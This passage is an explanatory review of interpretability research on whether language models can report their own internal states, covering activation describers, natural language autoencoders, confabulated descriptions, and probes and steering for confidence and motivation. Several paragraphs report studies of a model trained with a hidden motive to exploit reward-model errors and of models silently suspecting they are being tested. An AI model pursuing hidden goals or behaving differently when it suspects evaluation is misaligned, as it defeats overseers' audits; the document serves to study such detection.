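Injections are also artificial, since models never encounter them in training, and Lindsey acknowledges that experiments using them may misrepresent what models can do in ordinary use. A model that correctly noticed an injected pattern for "curiosity" might still be unable to recognise curiosity arising in a normal conversation, let alone measure it at 62 percent.

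Researchers could use the same method to test a claim about layers. They would inject a concept at one of several layers, adjust the strengths so that each injection was equally noticeable, and ask the model which layer they had used. They would need to vary the concepts so that the model couldn't learn to associate a word with a layer. Accuracy well above chance would be the first real evidence that a model can locate one of its own states.

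## Models trained to describe activations

Most of the models in the injection experiments had no special training in reporting on their activations, and such training can help a great deal. Singh and colleagues mention that a Qwen model fine-tuned for the task by Rivera and Africa detected 95.5 percent of injections and made no false reports. But to describe itself accurately, a model would also have to report what its activations contain.

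Most research on this harder task uses a set-up in which, unlike in a chat, a program records an activation from one model (the target) and inserts it into the input of another (the describer). The describer often starts out as a copy of the target. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the describer's prompt consists of a layer number, placeholder tokens where the program inserts the activations, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive.

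A model trained to describe activations receives an activation in its prompt, which also specifies the layer it came from. When a user asks a chatbot about its own state, the prompt contains no activation, and the chatbot's forward pass can't look one up by address.

### Three kinds of question with known answers

Belinda Li and colleagues trained describers on three kinds of question about a fixed target model, using answers that other tools had already supplied.

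Some questions were about what a feature responds to. The describer received the feature's pattern. If that pattern was strongest at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions.

The researchers also had the describer predict what would happen if they replaced part of the target's computation. They ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", swapped in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. The describer received the new activation and had to predict both.

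The remaining questions were about hints. The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: B", then answered it again without the hint. The describer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

| Question | Target | Target's own model, before training | Target's own model, after training | A different model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
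| What does this feature respond to? | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) |
| What would replacing these activations do? | Qwen3-8B | 5 | 64 | 54 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Did the hint matter? | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 83 | 58 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

For the first row, another language model scored similarity to the Neuronpedia description out of 100. The other two rows give the percentage of answers that were right in every part.

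A model can learn to give accurate answers to specific questions about its internals. The trained Llama's feature descriptions were even slightly better than Neuronpedia's at predicting where the features would activate, because some of Neuronpedia's descriptions, which were treated as the correct answers, were poor. Strictly speaking, the trained model describes the model as it was before training, because training changed its own weights but not the target's. Belinda Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people must still check such descriptions with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

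The scores before training are more relevant to ordinary chatbots. The hint question is the closest of the three to a normal conversation, because it consists entirely of text. Before this training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the examples so that about half of the answers changed. A chatbot's denial that a leading question influenced it is therefore very weak evidence that the question had no effect.

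### Does a copy only have the advantage of a shared format?

In all three tasks, the target's own model learned to describe it better than a different model did. Belinda Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues reply that it follows from how the models are built, since a model's layers already work with activations in that model's format, while a different model first has to learn a translation. Similarly, a German speaker understands a German diary better than a French speaker does, without special insight into the diarist.

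The study's results partly support this objection. Llama 3 8B, a closely related earlier model, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did (77 against 76). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64 when the table that translated between the two formats started with random numbers. When the researchers first trained the table to match the two models' activations, the score rose to 74. This training helped even more with whole activations, raising the score from 13 to 34, still well below the smaller model's 50. Translation therefore explains a good part of the smaller model's advantage, and a better translation might explain more.

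The hint question needs a different explanation, because no activation passes from one model to the other. The trained copy could work out what it would answer with and without the hint. Discussing a similar study, Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-simulation involves privileged access, but point out that a model could do it without representing any of its own states as states.

This dispute matters more for whether to call the result introspection than for whether to believe what a chatbot says about its internals. Every chatbot's activations are already in its own format, yet untrained Qwen got only 5 percent of the replacement questions right.

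### From an activation to text and back

Belinda Li's method requires correct answers to train on, which nobody has for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to train without them, using three copies of the same model.

The first copy, the target, processes a text, and a program records its activation at one token and one chosen layer. The second, the verbalizer, receives this activation in its prompt in place of a word's usual list of numbers, and writes four or five short passages describing it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The target never changes. Training adjusts the other two copies to reduce the average reconstruction error:

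$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from that description. The reconstructor learns directly from the difference between $R(z)$ and $h$, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

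The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on this error measure without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers started by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read pieces of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one ended. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. The verbalizer therefore learned from another model's guesses what a description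 of an activation should look like.

The method also scales every activation to the same length, which removes the original's overall strength from the verbalizer's input. Each verbalizer trains on activations from a single layer, so it never has to identify the layer.

### What the descriptions revealed

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any more. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. This steering worked about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended its line with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model used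 to choose its rhyme.

The descriptions also helped solve a practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

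The team also used five tests with known answers, and the descriptions became more informative on them as training went on. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 version improved from 83 to 86 percent on a test about properties of the text. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the descriptions provide information beyond what is in the text.

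Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. It reports such signs on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. The researchers warn that a rate of 20 percent wouldn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a test, and they recommend using the rates only for comparisons. A chatbot's "62% curiosity" deserves far less trust than these percentages, which come from a tool that works directly on activations.

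### A white jacket that wasn't in the text

The descriptions of the rabbit couplet also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims are common and that their frequency stayed about the same throughout training.

General claims are more reliable than specific ones. Zhang and Turner (2026) found in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* that the Opus 4.6 version's claims were plausible 64 percent of the time when they concerned a theme, 28 percent when they named a person or thing, and 24 percent when they gave a detail. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. This repetition differs from a chatbot repeating itself over ten sessions because the verbalizer gets a new activation for each token.

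The error rates look worse for open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. The original text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Lek and colleagues also trained their own version. In one example from it, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in a single passage.

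Yet the same descriptions were useful. A judge model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. In the versions the researchers retrained, the descriptions became less truthful during training but also more informative, and better at separating near-identical texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

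Anthropic's finding that false claims stayed level therefore may not hold for other models. Zhang and Turner, who trained a version for a small Qwen model, saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21 to 7.6 percent. All of these figures come from automated judges that compared the descriptions with the text. The judges could count a correct statement about what the model was going to write next as unsupported, so the figures may exaggerate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, though this can't explain the Kristopher Ellis case.

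### How a false detail can improve the reconstruction

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, but the description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. A small calculation shows why training might reward this kind of mistake.

Suppose an activation has only three entries, (6, 3, 1), standing for Korean history, official records and the identity of a king, and the average activation is zero. The verbalizer writes "an official record of Korean history", and the reconstructor produces (4, 3, 0). The squared error is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. If the verbalizer adds the wrong king's name, the reconstructor might produce (6, 3, −1), and the error falls to 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The squared length of the original is 46, so the true description recovers 89 percent of it and the false one 91 percent.

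The wrong name makes the third entry less accurate, but it also indicates to the reconstructor that the text is strongly about Korean history, which matters more to the score. The right name would score even higher, but the verbalizer may be unable to read such a small entry.

The researchers' own test is consistent with this. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it most, followed by a false but related claim, then an unrelated one. The pattern was noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of a claim whose content is false.

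Zhang and Turner asked Claude for deliberately false summaries and used them for an autoencoder's initial training. Only 0.7 percent of the resulting autoencoder's claims were plausible, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one that started from normal summaries. One likely reason is that the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, still reached 67 percent.

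Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but the average of left and right is zero, so it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single prediction. When they trained with a reward that gives credit for such partial information, the share of unsupported claims for one Gemma model was 61 percent instead of 78, and the descriptions were about as useful. So the confabulation comes partly from the training objective, and researchers may be able to reduce it further.

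Claims about what the model is doing are hard to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that makes two claims. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the description's score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

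Their argument is right about the score but weaker against the rabbit example, where the researchers also changed the activation and watched what the model wrote. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, such checks are hardest to make for hidden goals and deception, which are what people most want the tool to find. The deletion test doesn't help with these either, because it covered only claims about the text.

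A chatbot's description of itself doesn't get even this imperfect check. Nobody tries to rebuild an activation from "layers 41 to 47 hold my motivation circuits", and the chatbot's usual training doesn't reward it for writing descriptions that would make this possible.

### Describers that answer from their own knowledge

A describer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, so a correct answer may come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two earlier kinds of describer, one with special training and one without.

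One study began with a benchmark that other researchers had used to show that describers work. The target model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the describer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained describer got 64 percent of such questions right on average, and so did the same model when given only the text and the question. With a Ministral model, the trained describer got 61 percent and the model without activations got 68 percent.

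The researchers also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This method did at least as well as the trained describer on four of the six types of question. Success on this benchmark therefore shows that the activations still contain the text, but not that the describer has learned anything else about the target.

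To separate information in the target from information already in the describers, the team invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. When both the people and the attributes were made up, the describers got nothing right. In another version, the team shuffled real attributes so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes people might associate with each name. The describers' answers then matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

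The reverse experiment is more convincing, because low scores alone could mean that the activations didn't contain the answers. The researchers trained the describer, but not the target, on the invented people. A describer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, since the target had never learned these facts. The trained describer gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. It was taking facts from its own weights and attributing them to the target.

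These experiments used fairly small models and mostly factual questions, and they didn't test natural language autoencoders. Still, they show that a describer may fill gaps with its own knowledge even when it has the activation in its input. A chatbot answering a question about its circuits has at least as much opportunity to do this, since it can draw on everything it has read about neural networks.

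The same problem complicates one of the best results for natural language autoencoders. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers. The Haiku version had learned about these errors from documents about an invented Oxford study. AI agents investigating this version found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent without one. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although its own training text never mentioned the study.

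But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so the study was already in its weights. The activation seems to have mattered too, because autoencoders for a later layer didn't produce the same references. An investigator may not need to know where the clue came from, but anyone who claims that the model was thinking about the study at that moment does. Researchers could test this by giving activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still mentioned Oxford, the reference would be coming from its own weights.

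Knowing when a describer is guessing would also help. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) note that describers give no measure of confidence with their answers. They compared five ways of estimating confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word that never appears in their output. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the describer score each one. This works for a secret word, but not for a question like "What is motivating you?", because nobody has a complete list of the possible answers.

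## How to check a claimed neural correlate of confidence or motivation

A neural correlate is activity that accompanies a mental state, such as a brain pattern that appears when a person feels sure. Suppose a user asks Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, how sure it is of an answer, and it replies, "My confidence is a 23 percent rise in layers 90 to 96." The model invented this reply, but anyone can download the model, so researchers could test such a claim with every method they have.

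### Layers 90 to 96

The quickest check is to read the model's configuration file. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts one for a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It lists 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and 28,672 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 2,293,760 neurons. Meta gives the same figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The last layer is number 80, or 79 if counting starts from 0, so a claim about a neuron in layer 90 is false.

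The same address could exist in Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which has 126 layers, or in GPT-3, whose last layer is number 96. A model that has read about all three could easily confuse them.

Now suppose the user points out the mistake, and the model apologises and says it meant layers 70 to 76. The new claim passes, but an 80-layer model has 74 runs of seven consecutive layers, and every one of them would pass. The user has also told the model that its first answer was too high, so the correction isn't evidence that the model looked anything up.

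The repaired address could even match a published result by luck. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) looked for the layer whose activations best predict whether a model will answer correctly. In Llama 3.3 70B, which also has 80 layers, the best layer was 76 for general trivia, 40 for questions about Olympic medals and 32 for simple arithmetic. The paper tested only every fourth layer, and on the medal questions, layer 76 did nearly as well as layer 40. It also numbers layers from 0, so if the chatbot numbers them from 1, its "layers 70 to 76" stops one layer short of the paper's layer 76.

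### Six more checks

If a claim names a location that could exist in the model, six checks remain. Probing and steering require access to the model's weights, but a user can do the rest at least partly through an ordinary chat.

| Check | A false claim it catches | A false claim it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quantity and its baseline | A percentage of nothing in particular | A precise claim that is wrong |
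| Ask the same question about another model | A general belief about AI, presented as a self-report | An invention that the model makes only about itself |
| Measure the state with a probe on fresh examples | A signal that doesn't exist | A signal that exists but affects nothing |
| Steer the state, and watch both behaviour and report | A real signal that the report doesn't depend on | An effect that any strong disturbance would have |
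| Compare with random directions and related states | General disruption, or a mix-up with something like familiarity | An effect that occurs with only one prompt |
| Repeat with other wordings | A result that depends on one prompt | A mistake that every wording shares |

### What rose by 23 percent?

"Confidence" could mean how often the model is right, the probability it assigns to its answer, or how sure it says it is. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures how reliably a model knows an answer by asking it the same question 20 times at a temperature of 1. If 15 answers are correct, the figure is 75 percent, and zero always means that none were correct.

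A probe's score doesn't. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues calculate theirs as

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the average activation before correct answers minus the average before incorrect ones, and $\mu$ is the point halfway between those averages. A rise from 1.00 to 1.23 is 23 percent. If someone put the zero ten units lower, the same rise would go from 11.00 to 11.23, which is 2 percent. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem.

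A testable version would be "At the last token of the question, the layer-76 score is one standard deviation above its average for 1,000 trivia questions." It may be false, but a measurement could show that.

### Asking about another model

The user could next ask Llama how confidence appears inside Qwen, or ask Qwen how it appears inside Llama. If every answer is "a rise of 20-odd percent in the late layers", the original reply probably came from general ideas about neural networks. The user can check claimed error rates in the same way, by asking about AI agents in general instead of "you".

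It also helps to ask for the reading after some questions that Llama got right in all 20 attempts and some that it never got right. If the reply is "23 percent" every time, it isn't tracking confidence. If the figure varies, Llama may only be judging how hard the questions look, which an outsider could also do.

An answer that different models share can still be true, just as "I have two kidneys" is true of most people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predicted correctness poorly in all six models they tested, so "my early layers carry little confidence" would be about right for any of them.

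### Signals that predict a right answer

Research on internal signals of confidence goes back at least to 2022. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that early Anthropic models could estimate numerically how uncertain they were about multiple-choice answers. Kadavath's team also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. The predictions were reasonably good, but less so on new kinds of tasks. The team released no code, and the models were not public.

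Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a similar test on open models. They recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They built a probe from trivia questions alone, then tried it on other subjects. The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

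| Questions | Probe | Predictor that sees only the question's text | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The text-only predictor matters because some questions are hard for everyone. On trivia, it beat the probe in the other five models, so much of the apparent inner confidence there can come from the question itself. The probe did much better when the subject changed, so fresh examples should include new subjects. On the word problems the probe was useless, so its signal isn't a general measure of confidence.

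Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, studied individual facts, because a model may be able to say who directed a film but not when it came out. Their probe on the smallest Gemma 2 model classified facts as known or forgotten with 82 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 51 percent. But the definition of "known" was generous. A word of the correct answer counted towards it if the word was among the 500 most likely tokens, which is a much weaker requirement than answering correctly.

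### Where a stated percentage comes from

None of these studies explains how a model turns such a signal into a sentence like "I'm 80 percent sure." Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this process in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence, in most experiments by choosing from a list of categories. The two tokens that mattered most were the line break right after the answer and the colon just before the rating.

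Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, stores the result, and retrieves it later.

The researchers then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. If the model had been confident about its answer and the replacement came from a case where it had been unsure, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. A replacement from another confident case had much less effect.

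They also blocked attention between tokens in a short prompt that asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the rating in about 21 percent of trials. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10 percent, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. So the model wasn't computing its confidence from scratch at the colon.

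The confidence rating reflects more than token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10 percent for measures based on the answer's probabilities.

A stated confidence percentage is therefore much better grounded than "62% curiosity", because it depends on something the model computed about its answer. In Gemma, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well (0.71 on the scale above). But the researchers had mostly stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, and they consider this mechanism the main way the model produces a rating, not the only one.

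Probes could read confidence even from tokens where steering had no effect, so a probe result alone can't show that a model uses the information.

### Changing the signal

If Llama's reply reflects its confidence, increasing the signal should raise the number it gives, perhaps from 23 to 35 percent. Llama should also behave more confidently, because otherwise the researchers may have changed only how it talks.

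In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. At the strongest steering settings, the model declined 66.5 percent of the time when they steered it towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when they steered it towards high confidence.

The effect is impressively large, but it's less clear what was steered. The steering vector came from comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than option 5 with questions where the gap was small, so it could partly be a tendency to pick option 5. The analysis attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift partly by the probability of option 5, which is nearly the same as declining. Checking whether the same vector also changes stated confidence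 would help. The study of confidence ratings used the same model but different vectors, so the two studies together don't show that one signal drives both the behaviour and the reported confidence.

The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4 percent of the time. Anyone checking its claim about layers 70 to 76 would need a different prompt or behaviour, such as how readily it changes an answer.

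Steering with random directions of the same strength shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Related states need separate tests, because an unsure model may also be dealing with an unfamiliar topic or writing in a hesitant tone. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues checked that none of the answers in their data contained words like "maybe". Han and colleagues checked their groups of task-specific neurons by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. If the same groups had appeared there, they might only have reflected shared vocabulary. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language tasks from the rest, but not the different kinds of reasoning from each other.

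Results can depend on how a prompt is worded. In a later experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma decline more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100, and used the one that worked best. If they had tried only the original prompt, they might have concluded that Gemma can't follow such a rule, but a reader who sees only the best prompt's results might overestimate how reliably Gemma follows it. With self-reports, asking about a state can also change it.

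### A real signal and an invented story

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one set of probes to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked, but their directions in the activations were nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

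Steering along a direction for stated confidence changed Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence rating on maths questions from 18 to 86 percent. The prompt asked only for a rating, so the model hadn't solved the questions before giving one.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have good information about their own accuracy but fail to put it into words. The angle between the probes is weak support for this, because perpendicular probes can carry the same information. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that all tracked the same preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). Miao and Ungar's steering result is more persuasive. When they read the accuracy signal and steered the stated confidence to match it, the ratings became four to seven times better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the models were right.

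A model can contain a real confidence signal and still make poor use of it when stating its confidence as a number. Where the signal is located is a separate claim. Suppose researchers find that layers 70 to 76 of Llama carry such a signal, and that steering it changes the model's behaviour. The reply would then be right about the layers, but it could still be a lucky guess. Atkinson and colleagues call a model that reports accurately through an ungrounded process a "correct confabulator". They compare the components behind a model's choices with those behind its reports. This can separate groups of models, but the groups overlap, so it can't show whether one model's reports are grounded, or whether one sentence is.

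The steering check would have to do that, by showing whether "23 percent" changes along with the signal.

### What a claim about motivation needs

Researchers can check a measure of confidence against whether answers to factual questions are right. Motivation has no such outside standard, so they have to define it by behaviour before they can look for a correlate.

Psychologists use "motivation" to mean whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards a goal. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, applied this definition to five models and more than 1,300 tasks. The models rated their motivation for each task, chose between pairs of tasks in separate sessions, and carried tasks out while another model judged the results. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated with performance, at 0.33 to 0.41.

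However, the kind of task explained 68 percent of the variation in the ratings. The models gave a low rating to counting from 1 to 1 billion, which no chatbot could finish in one reply, so difficulty may explain some of the link between ratings and performance. People who had never seen the ratings guessed how motivated a typical human and a typical AI would be, and their guesses together explained 43 percent of the variation across 60 tasks. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which looks more like something they learned from human writing than a fact about a chatbot. Nahum and colleagues make no claim about an internal state.

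Gilg and colleagues had models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a preference score for each task, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' internal activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions for Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured preferences, higher than those of a probe that used only a representation of the task's text. They then added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Gemma chose the first task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on the sign, while random directions had no effect.

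This is about the best evidence there is for an internal correlate of wanting something, but it still wouldn't support a claim like "layers 41 to 47 hold my motivation circuits". Steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, so even a well-tested correlate may have no single location. The same kind of steering didn't work on Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, which suggests it measures something broader than preference, perhaps overlapping with confidence.

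The probe's scores also depend on the character the model is playing. Gemma's probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but a prompt that set up an evil character reversed the order. A model's report about "my motivation" would therefore have to specify which character it describes.

Testing which of two tasks a model prefers measures only the start of motivated behaviour. To support the claim that curiosity kept a model working on a puzzle, researchers could give it hard puzzles that it may abandon at any point and measure how long it continues. Strengthening the supposed motivation signal should make the model persist longer on puzzles of equal difficulty, rather than simply improve its ability or lengthen all its replies. Researchers would need to see this effect before it made sense to ask whether the model's account of its motivation changes too.

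### When the company publishes neither dimensions nor weights

Outsiders can't run the configuration check on a closed model, and they can't probe or steer it. If such a model outputs the claim that its confidence is in layers 90 to 96, nobody outside the company can confirm or disprove it.

They can still ask what the 23 percent refers to, ask other models the same question, and vary the wording. They can also test stated confidence against results. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 800 should be right. This test shows whether the number is useful, but not where it came from.

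Some companies' programming interfaces also return token probabilities, which allow a little more checking. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used them to study GPT-4o. The model declined to answer 56.6 percent of questions when given that option, and the probabilities from an earlier session without the option helped predict which ones. After a correction for overconfidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77 percent confidence. The confidence measure had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject. This is good evidence that information related to confidence influences GPT-4o's choices, but the researchers had to switch to Gemma to intervene on the signal.

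Results from an open model can't simply replace the missing results from a closed one, as the failure to steer Qwen's preferences shows. The company that owns the closed model could run the full set of checks and publish the probe's scores on fresh examples, along with the effects of steering with the probe's direction and with random directions, without releasing the weights. Outsiders would still have to trust the measurements, but they could choose the test questions and wordings.
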